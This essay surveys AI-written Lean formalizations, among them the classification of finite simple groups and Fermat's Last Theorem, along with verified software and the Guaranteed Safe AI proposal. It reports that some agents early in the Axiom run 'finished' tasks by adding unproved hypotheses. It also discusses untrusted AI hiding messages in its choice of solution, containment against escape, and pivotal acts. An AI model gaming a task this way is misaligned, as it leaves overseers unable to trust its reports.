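For the classification of finite simple groups, somebody would have to define the sporadic groups again without looking at Tau Ceti's definitions, then prove in Lean that the two sets of definitions agree. A mistake could survive only if both sets contained it. That is unlikely if two groups of mathematicians write them, but more likely if the same AI model writes both.

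## What the intermediate results are worth to mathematicians

Axiom's formal proof of the classification contains about two million definitions and proved statements, and Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains more than half a million theorems and lemmas. In each case, the final check shows that these parts together prove the main theorem. Nearly everyone already believed both theorems, so much of the value of the formal proofs must come from the parts. Formalizing them can expose errors in published work, and others may be able to reuse the results.

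### Errors in published proofs

The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but a large part, on "quasithin" groups, was missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied that part in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof, and a further correction followed in 2008.

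In October 2026, engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of AI agents that turned this literature into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, according to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Axiom gave the agents a blueprint, so they did not have to plan the whole proof themselves. The blueprint, displayed on the project's website (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*), draws on 139 papers and books and divides the proof into 108 milestones.

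*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, describes the run in most detail. Axiom split the milestones into about 380 tasks, and agents began claiming them on 2 October. Early on, some agents "finished" a task by adding a hypothesis that nobody had proved, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on such hypotheses. By 10 October the agents had proved that the Monster is a simple group. On 13 October they wrote code all day but completed only one milestone, because the remaining tasks were so large that nobody could tell how much of each was left. Axiom divided these tasks further and required agents to explain how the smaller results would combine into the needed result.

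The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were misprints, wrong entries in tables or missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the literature that the project had to resolve. For example, a lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's work states that two quantities are equal, but agents found that for the group SL₂(5) one is 1 and the other is 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later step had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

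The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps identify a whole group from a small part of it. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines a group G as unbalanced if it has an involution t for which O(C(t)) doesn't lie inside O(G). An involution is an element that does nothing when applied twice, and its centralizer C(t) consists of the elements that commute with it. For any group H, O(H) is the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. Normal subgroups are the ones that let mathematicians break a group into smaller groups, and a simple group has only two, itself and the identity alone.

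The rearrangements of seven cards that use an even number of swaps form a simple group G, and O(G) contains only the identity. Let t be the rearrangement that swaps cards 1 and 2 and also swaps cards 3 and 4. The three rotations of cards 5, 6 and 7, including the one that leaves them in place, commute with t and make up O(C(t)), so G is unbalanced.

The theorem traces any such imbalance to a component of the group that comes from a short list of simple groups. Gilman and Solomon (1979) stated it in *Finite Groups with Small Unbalancing 2-Components*, when it was still a conjecture. Their list includes all the groups of even rearrangements of an odd number of objects, so it includes the seven-card group.

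John Walter's 1986 proof relied on the claim that a certain operation, applied to a group in a particular family, always leads to another group in that family. The agents found a counterexample that starts from PSL₂(49), a group of 2 × 2 matrices whose entries come from a number system with 49 elements. Raising every entry to the 7th power is a symmetry of this group. Doing it twice raises the entries to the 49th power, which changes nothing in this number system, so the symmetry is an involution. The entries it leaves unchanged form a smaller number system with 7 elements, so the operation leads to PSL₂(7). Another Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), explains that Walter's family excludes this group because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of 2.

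The theorem is true all the same, but Axiom needed a different proof. Group theorists have been writing a "second-generation" proof of the classification, but 虎嗅网 reports that borrowing from it would have added many new dependencies. Axiom instead consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the original work, and found a route that uses a theory Solomon published in 1976. For this route, the agents proved a new result, "preservation of simple tops", which shows that certain simple components survive when one passes between subgroups. After the run, Axiom's mathematicians noticed a shorter route that doesn't need the new result.

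None of this changes what anyone believes about finite groups, and mathematicians find errors without AI too. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022) keep a list of corrections to the second-generation volumes and thank 18 people by name for finding errors. Such a list contains only the errors readers happened to notice, while formalizing a proof requires someone to go through every step.

But Lean doesn't certify Axiom's list of errors. The list may be incomplete, because an agent that meets a faulty step can find another argument without mentioning the fault. It may also include correct passages that an agent misread. A specific counterexample such as PSL₂(49) is more trustworthy, because any group theorist can check it.

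Smaller projects find errors as well. Theo, a system built by Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, found a gap in a proof published at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, while checking each step against the paper's literal definitions. Theo still formalized the paper's main theorem, so the theorem is true if the earlier results the paper cites are correct. Theo formalized only five STOC papers, too few to estimate how common such gaps are.

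### Whether the parts match their names

In the Lean proof by Anthropic's agents, the theorems named after Ribet, Wiles, Mazur, and Langlands and Tunnell are restricted versions, and none "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem", according to the project's own documentation. Claude wrote this assessment two weeks after the run, and Anthropic published it.

Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, examined how much the Lean code differs from the published papers. One AI agent compared each selected part of a paper with the code, and another checked the comparison and looked for code that the first had overlooked. The formal proof follows the classical strategy, but some of its intermediate results are narrower than the published ones, and others use different definitions. None of the differences that Asher investigated was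 a mathematical error in the papers or the code.

One difference concerns what it means for an elliptic curve to be modular. Slightly simplified, the Lean definition is:

```lean
def ModularAtLevel (W : WeierstrassCurve ℤ) (N : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ f : CuspForm (Gamma0 N) 2, f.IsNormalizedEigenform ∧
    ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → GoodPrime W p → ¬ p ∣ N → coeff f p = a W p
```

Here W is the curve's equation, with whole-number coefficients, and f is a modular form of level N. The last line requires the coefficient of qᵖ in f to equal a number found by counting the equation's solutions in remainders after division by p. This must hold for every prime p that doesn't divide N, except the few at which the equation behaves badly. The curve y² + y = x³ − x², whose numbers match the coefficients of the level 11 product, meets this definition with N = 11.

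Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, whose exposition the agents followed, define modularity geometrically. An elliptic curve is modular if there is a map onto it from the curve X₀(N), where N is a number calculated from the elliptic curve. On paper, deep theorems connect the matching numbers with this map, but Asher did not find a formal version of that connection in the code. The agents didn't need one, since matching numbers were enough for the rest of their proof. But one well-known method of finding rational points on elliptic curves starts from the map, so a mathematician who wanted to formalize that method would first have to formalize the connection.

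Some other results in the code apply only to Frey curves that come from a supposed solution of Fermat's equation. That is all the proof requires, but these results have no content of their own. No solution exists, so there are no such curves, and someone could prove both that all of them have a property and that none do. Ribet's own theorem applies to modular forms that exist, so mathematicians can use it for other purposes.

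The agents had good reason to prove the narrow versions. They had only one goal, and proving a theorem in full generality can take far more work than the next step needs. In any project that accepts work solely because it contributes to a certified goal, workers are likely to prove only what the goal requires, and their intermediate results may be worth little outside the project.

### Repeated code and software updates

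Even a general result is hard to reuse if nobody can find it or keep it working. The Fermat agents wrote each proof in isolation, and the code is repetitive. By Claude's count, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, and more than 300 files declare the same basic lemma. The published code also has no comments, because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping and the team removed them.

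Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured something similar in 96 projects from OpenAI's library. Aryal estimated how many steps could be saved by proving repeated arguments once as lemmas, and how much of that saving the proofs achieved. For example, if a proof needs the same ten-step argument in three places, writing it out each time takes 30 steps, while proving it once and citing it three times takes 13, a saving of 17. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving, compared with 73% for Mathlib's.

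A lemma that a proof uses only once makes the proof longer, because stating the lemma adds a step. In OpenAI's library, 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Part of the difference in savings comes from tactics that search for proofs automatically. Among proofs that don't use these tactics, the figures are 55% and 86%. Mathlib's contributors also revise their code so that others can build on it, whereas an AI prover usually stops once Lean accepts the proof. The comparison therefore reflects different aims as well as different skill.

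Poor organisation creates a lot of work when the software changes. Lean and Mathlib release new versions often, and a proof that compiled under one version may fail under the next because a theorem has a new name or a tactic behaves differently. Moving the Fermat project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%), and 5,672 of those needed individual repair.

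The project already contains much code meant to prevent this. Some tactics automatically use every suitable fact in the library, so adding a fact to Mathlib can change what they do. Nearly a third of the Fermat code, by bytes, consists of generated openings that switch off many of these facts so that each proof always runs under the same conditions.

The certificate for Fermat's Last Theorem stays valid when Lean and Mathlib are updated, because anyone can keep the old versions and check the old proof again. But updates matter to someone who wants to use an intermediate theorem in new work, because that work will normally rely on the current Mathlib.

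Mathlib would not accept the code as it stands. Claude's assessment gives several reasons:

| Mathlib's practice | The Fermat code |
|---|---|
| Prove a general theorem once | Restricted versions, with many repeated statements |
| Explain every definition and major theorem in a comment | No comments |
| Keep files under 1,500 lines (2 exceptions) | More than 900 longer files |
| Rarely change Lean's limits on computation (5 places) | About 11,700 files set their own limits, some with none at all |
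| Contributors must understand everything an AI wrote for them | Almost all machine-written, and nobody has refereed it as mathematics |

A machine can easily satisfy some of these rules, for instance by splitting long files. The rule about understanding is harder to satisfy because someone has to read the code. Mathlib also had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting by the middle of 2026, and 13 million more lines would overwhelm its reviewers. Claude suggests that people could use parts of the proof as a reference while writing their own general versions for Mathlib. They could consult several theories that the agents had to build because Mathlib lacked them, including Hecke algebras and Néron models.

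### Correctness and understanding

Avigad and colleagues argue that when nobody seriously doubted a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only for what it offers beyond correctness. They want formal libraries that help people generalize results, connect different fields and improve definitions. Their main example is the eight-dimensional sphere-packing proof that the AI system Gauss completed in February. The original team tried to clean up the AI-written code, then decided to throw it away and start again, still with a lot of help from AI. They conclude that a bad formalization is worse than none, partly because it could discourage people from producing a good one.

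In *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics*, Dong, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain that a formal proof can lack intuition and motivation. For example, if two random quantities are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The proof is easy to write down, but mathematicians remember the fact by picturing Pythagoras' theorem. Independent quantities behave like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so typical spreads of 3 and 4 combine to 5, not 7. They think reading an AI-written proof can be painful because every step is correct but the reader gets no sense of the motivation.

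They don't think pictures are enough, since a strategy may fail when somebody tries to carry it out. Their prototype for the Weil conjectures, a set of results in number theory, connects an informal overview to more detailed versions of the argument, down to the formal proof. A reader can start at whatever level is useful, so the machine-checked details have a use even if nobody reads them from beginning to end.

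Checking matters much more when a theorem is new. Buzzard reports on Xena that a sign error has led to the retraction of three of the papers OpenAI released in October. None of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected a proof with such an error, though the author might then have found a correct one. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean code was key to the Navier–Stokes result, because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible and the code left little doubt that the solution was right.

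Mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers in Lean. Mitchell Taylor does this, and his *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model. If the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, a referee no longer has to check every line for mistakes and can focus on whether the result is interesting and the explanation clear. This would save referees substantial time even if nobody reused the Lean code.

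Soltani Moakhar and colleagues want to extend this from single papers to the literature. Theo treats cited results as axioms, much as referees check a paper without rechecking its references. Once someone formalizes a cited paper, its theorem can replace the axiom, and people would only have to check that the two statements match. But the restricted theorems in the Fermat proof wouldn't help here, because a paper that cites Ribet's theorem in its general form needs an axiom that the restricted "Ribet" doesn't prove.

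Supporters of AI formalization can answer that narrow, disposable code results from the goals people set. On 4 November Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* contrasts the classification project, which was organized around a single theorem, with the Stacks library, whose 16 million lines are meant for use in other proofs. The agents had a great advantage because hundreds of mathematicians had spent two decades stating these results in general form and recording which ones depend on which.

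Lean has checked every proof in the library, but Axiom doesn't treat that as sufficient. It divides the library into StacksFrontier, which AI agents wrote and nobody has yet reviewed, and StacksCore, which people have compared with the original text and brought up to Mathlib's standards. The library is a month old, so it is too early to know how much mathematicians will use it or how quickly volunteers can move code from StacksFrontier to StacksCore.

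Avigad and his colleagues praise two pieces of AI-written mathematics, OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because both contributed to understanding and other mathematicians built on them. They object that the Fermat code probably has little lasting value, which seems right for most of its 13 million lines. The objection is weaker for the classification, where the agents corrected a proof that mathematicians had relied on for forty years.

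People can guard against narrow results by writing the general statements first. The Annals Challenge, a project listed in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026), aims to state the theorems of a leading journal, the *Annals of Mathematics*, in Lean without proving them. If an AI prover's goal were Ribet's full theorem, a proof of a version about Frey curves would not count, because the kernel would reject it as a proof of the full theorem. But no formal statement can guarantee that a person would learn something from its proof.

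## What changes when the goal is not a theorem

Mathematicians often hope to learn something from a proof, but people who use a verified program seldom care how its proof goes, as long as the program works. Programmers also write in formal languages, so they can often state exactly what a program should do and prove that it does. This makes software the closest case to mathematics. If the goal is to prevent a blackout or an epidemic, somebody first has to describe part of the world in a formal language, and no proof assistant can check that the description is accurate.

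### A short specification: zlib

The library zlib compresses data, and a great deal of software relies on it. In early 2026 an AI system with no special training in theorem proving rewrote it in Lean, as de Moura relates. The new version, lean-zip, passed the library's tests. The AI system then proved the following theorem about it, given here with shorter names:

```lean
theorem round_trip (input : ByteArray) (effort : UInt8)
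    (small : input.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress input effort) = .ok input
```

Here `input` is any sequence of bytes, `effort` sets how hard the program tries to compress it, and `small` is the condition that the input is smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte. The last line states the conclusion that compressing the input and then decompressing the result succeeds and returns the original data.

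This covers every input below the size limit, which no set of tests could do. But a "compressor" that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, because it doesn't require the output to be smaller. The theorem also doesn't cover decompressing a damaged or malicious file that `compress` never produced. Other proofs and the tests fill some of these gaps, but somebody has to notice the gaps first.

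The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early, then told Claude to look for faults. Claude mostly used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any made it crash. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code in more than 105 million runs, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

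One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this code, and it used the stated size of an archive's contents without checking it. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other was in Lean's runtime, code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum overflowed and wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could read far more data than that into them. The theorem is about mathematical functions, and a running program matches those functions only if the compiler and the runtime work.

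Even so, the proof seems to have provided real protection. Developers were still fixing memory errors in the original C library in 2026, after decades of use. According to zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, one function could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer.

### Who writes the specification

Sometimes a specification is easy to write because a simple, slow program already does the right thing. De Moura wrote three lines of Lean that apply an operation to every entry in a tree-shaped data structure. He asked an AI system for an optimised version and a proof that the two versions always give the same result. It returned 70 lines of code and proof. He had to understand only his own three lines and the one-line theorem stating that the two versions agree.

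In a larger test, ten agents spent a weekend building Radix, a small programming language, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean. They proved, for example, that none of five optimisations changes a program's result. De Moura wrote none of the code, so the agents also supplied the 16 rules that define what a Radix program means. If one of those rules made an "if" statement run the wrong branch, an interpreter with the same mistake would still match the rules and the proof would go through, so somebody has to read the rules to catch such errors.

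People can also specify and verify software that already exists. Microsoft uses Lean and a tool called Aeneas to verify the Rust code that its engineers wrote for SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. Signal Shot, a more public project described in Lean's slides from June 2026, aims to verify both the protocol and the Rust code of the messaging service Signal. In such cases the engineers keep changing the code, so the proofs have to change with it.

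Specialists can get specifications wrong too. De Moura reports that Veil, a Lean tool for verifying systems of cooperating computers, exposed an inconsistency in an earlier verification of one such system. Two other tools had missed it.

### Long specifications: CompCert and seL4

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave as the source code requires. Stating that theorem requires a formal definition of what C programs mean, which is much more work to write than the requirement that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In 2011 researchers looked for errors in compilers by generating random C programs, and used about six years of processor time testing CompCert. They found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's verified stages. The errors they found in CompCert were in its front end, which the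 proof didn't cover.

The microkernel seL4 has an even broader set of proofs. (An operating system's kernel, which is unrelated to Lean's kernel, controls the hardware and keeps programs apart.) seL4's developers used the proof assistant Isabelle, which also has a `sorry` placeholder, and removed the last `sorry` from their main proof on 29 July 2009.

The kernel's proofs form layers that combine much as lemmas do. One theorem is that the C code does exactly what the specification describes. Another, proved for some processors, is that the compiled machine code does what the C code does. A third is that any system meeting the specification prevents programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. It follows that the machine code on those processors prevents this too. The specification has to describe everything the kernel can do, and the kernel's developers still run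 tests, partly to find out whether the specification describes what they meant.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, even in the versions of seL4 that have proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users must take on trust. The table below shows some of these assumptions alongside known problems, including two from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

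| Assumption | Known problem |
|---|---|
| The code that manages caches, which hold copies of recently used memory, is correct | Until July 2026, a program with enough permissions could crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors |
| The kernel correctly saves and restores the processor's state when it switches between programs | On some Arm systems, one program could overwrite a value that belonged to another |
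| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | Developers have found small defects in code of this kind |
| Devices that access memory directly behave properly | A faulty device driver could overwrite the kernel |
| The model of the hardware includes every way that information can leak | The developers know this to be false |

The last assumption matters for protecting secrets. If two programs share a cache, one can time its own memory accesses and work out from the slow ones which parts of memory the other has used. In 2026 developers completed a proof that seL4 prevents secrets from leaking between programs on 64-bit Arm processors, but the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes unfinished work on timing leaks. In a message to a security mailing list, Alan Coopersmith (2026) recalled that formal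 proofs gave no defence against Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, because processors behaved differently from the models of them.

The seL4 developers argue that a complete list of assumptions is an achievement, since it reduces what people must trust from many thousands of lines of code to a few small pieces. Events in 2026 support them. The cache fault was in an area that had always been on the list. Later that year the developers audited code that the proofs don't cover, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the problems they fixed. But an attacker with a capable AI system can also read the list.

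### Building on a model of the world

A processor is at least a machine that engineers designed to follow a manual. Nobody designed the weather, a cell or a city, so any formal description of them starts as somebody's theory. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build safety guarantees on such descriptions anyway. The group includes Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who wrote the manifesto *Provably safe systems*. Their design has three parts:

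- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The result is a conditional proof with one child that nobody will ever be able to prove, namely that the model fits the world.

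Nora Ammann, another member of the group, makes the best case for this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Testing can't cover every situation a powerful AI system might meet, and people already expect more than a few successful trials from aircraft and nuclear power plants. Every safety plan also relies on assumptions about the world, but this one at least puts them in writing so other people can examine them.

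She also argues that a model can be useful without being precise. Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a water tank that must never get hotter than 90°C. The tank is now at 60°C or below, and according to the model, the heater warms it by 1 to 3 degrees a minute. The AI system proposes to leave the heater on for ten minutes. The verifier can prove that this is safe without knowing the tank's exact temperature or the heater's exact power, because the tank can reach at most 60 + 10 × 3 = 90°C.

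A model like this is a "sound overapproximation". It allows for more than will actually happen, but it never rules out anything that could.

Ammann adds two safeguards in case the model is wrong. A monitor compares the model's predictions with the tank's actual temperature and turns the heater off if the tank warms by more than 3 degrees in a minute. The main system must also keep the tank in a state where a simple backup can still take over safely. If the backup only turns the heater off, the main system may run for another minute only if the tank is at 87°C or below.

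These safeguards help, but a monitor can react only after the model has failed. If a faulty heater warms the tank from 87°C by 4 degrees in a minute, the water reaches 91°C before the monitor can react. The proof would still be valid, since it covers only heaters that never exceed 3 degrees a minute.

### Whether good enough models exist

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann answers, argues that people won't get strong guarantees about the AI threats that worry them most, because nobody can model those threats precisely. One of his examples is a proof that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful. He thinks predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating the whole human body.

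Ammann replies that a cautious model could work with much less. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. Each comparison involves a patch of cell surface with a radius of only about 100 nanometres. Because it is cautious, such a test would also forbid some useful gene therapies. She concedes that current capabilities aren't sufficient for the wider defence system she would build on this approach.

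Omohundro gives a simpler answer in a comment on her post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This seems much more feasible because the theorem is now about a machine and a list. But the board still has to answer the difficult biological question without help from the proof.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that formal models of biology are anywhere near possible, and compares what they would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's post, he also objects that supporters choose closed, well-understood settings when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but turn to powerful general AI systems when they discuss why it is needed. He thinks it is laughable to claim that sound models of the difficult cases could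 be useful. A model in which the heater might warm the tank by up to 1,000 degrees a minute is sound, but no plan that used the heater would pass.

Ammann accepts part of this. She doesn't think the approach can produce a safe chatbot, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open as ordinary language. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes, and hopes that many narrow applications would add up to broad protection. This is reasonable, but it leaves out much of what people use AI for. Another commenter asked what a sound model of human psychology would look like, and how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Ammann's answer is to keep powerful systems from interacting directly with people, which avoids the problem only for work that doesn't require such interaction.

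Ammann also wants the verifier to prove, where possible, that a solution is the only one. The factors of 8,051 in increasing order can only be 83 and 97, so an AI system asked for them can only answer or refuse, and it cannot hide a message in its answer. A power company, however, could run its grid safely in millions of ways, and an untrusted system could use its choice among them to pass on information or favour its own ends. Where requiring a unique solution is impractical, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

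**A guarantee can be a probability.** Dickson took supporters to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may instead limit the probability of harm. This is fair, but that probability is still calculated inside the model. Suppose a proof limits the risk of an accident to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk is one in ten. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model is wrong, which a better proof wouldn't reduce.

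**The proof may describe a different machine.** Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser has to know that the synthesiser on the bench is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and nothing added. This problem doesn't arise with a mathematical theorem. Ammann would use cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also have to make sure nobody had tampered with the hardware.

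When Ammann wrote in early 2025, AI provers had recently gone from solving 26% of a standard set of competition problems to 63%, and she expected further progress to make verification easy. She was right, and proofs are no longer the main obstacle. She also hoped that AI would help people write world models, but she didn't want it to write them alone, because its mistakes or hidden aims could end up in the model. People would therefore have to read and understand what it proposed. The formalization projects are not encouraging on this point. Even in pure mathematics, it was hard to find anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, where a mistake would hurt nobody.

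Some world models work well. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest part to model was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented this contact with three imaginary springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann points out that this model had no proven limit on its error. None was needed, because the worst possible outcome was a lost point.

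### What to ask an AI that outputs only proofs

One way to avoid world models is to use powerful AI only for mathematics. On 5 September 2021, in a published conversation with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone.

Yudkowsky said that it ruled out very little, and that the hard part was finding a use for such a system. He expected that once a few groups could build dangerously powerful AI, somebody would have three months to two years to stop everyone else from destroying the world with it. He called an action that achieves this a pivotal act. He said that if proving theorems were enough for a pivotal act, it would immediately become the obvious line of research.

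In his deliberately far-fetched example, aliens promise to hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about the prime factors of whole numbers. People might then be able to build a system that found the proof through an enormous memory and a very deep search, even if it never understood mathematics as deeply as they do. He thought such a system might be much easier to build safely than one that pursues goals in the world.

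Ngo was more interested in whether AI systems could solve the problem of making AI safe. He saw theorem proving as a clear first case and scientific problems as the next step. Yudkowsky thought this step was much larger than Ngo did. A program can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific answer themselves. A scientist must also form hypotheses about the real world and often has to design experiments, which means choosing actions for their effects. Ngo suggested an AI system that only analyses data from a particle collider it didn't build or run. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be less dangerous, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act that used it.

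In Yudkowsky's dialogue about an oracle that proves only theorems chosen beforehand, Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. An AI system proved the hypothesis in November 2026, in the Lean proof that Andrew Sutherland checked, but Bob's question still applies. He estimates that such an oracle would advance his own field, the theory of safe AI, by only a week or a month.

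The AI provers of 2026 also differ greatly from the narrow system in the story about the aliens. The models that rewrote zlib and proved Fermat's Last Theorem were general-purpose. Yudkowsky had warned that skill in mathematics might bring other skills with it, just as a system that learned to drive red cars could nearly drive blue ones. The new provers can't be used to test this warning, because their developers trained them on far more than mathematics. But their users can't count on the safety of a system that knows only mathematics, and the proof checker limits only which answers people accept, so it doesn't restrict what the AI system can do.

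*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using a proof-only system to earn perhaps $100 billion in fields such as finance and materials science. The money would pay for an international organisation to monitor dangerous AI research and persuade people to stop it. The system might also help the organisation break codes. One commenter objected that this was two plans, one for getting rich and one for saving the world with a lot of money. Proofs would help mainly with the first, and nothing could certify that the organisation would use its power well.

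*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* considers an oracle whose answers people can check. Such an oracle could prove theorems, design software and hardware to a specification, and find weaknesses in other people's software. According to the post, these abilities would bring wealth and power but probably wouldn't amount to a pivotal act. The main obstacle, as Bob said, is that nobody has mathematically defined the questions that matter most. Several of these abilities could also do harm. A checkable answer isn't necessarily safe to have, since a working attack on a computer system is as easy to check as a proof.

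The theorems most worth requesting may be about software. People can state many of them in advance, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory, and can benefit from the result without understanding the proof. Commenters on Ammann's post disagreed about how much this matters for AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but doesn't consider it an AI safety agenda. Others replied that a developer's caution does little good if somebody can steal its most powerful model, and that security also helps to contain AI systems that people don't trust. They have a good point, because verified software could make both theft and escape harder. It would still fall far short of a pivotal act, and people would have to check the hardware some other way.
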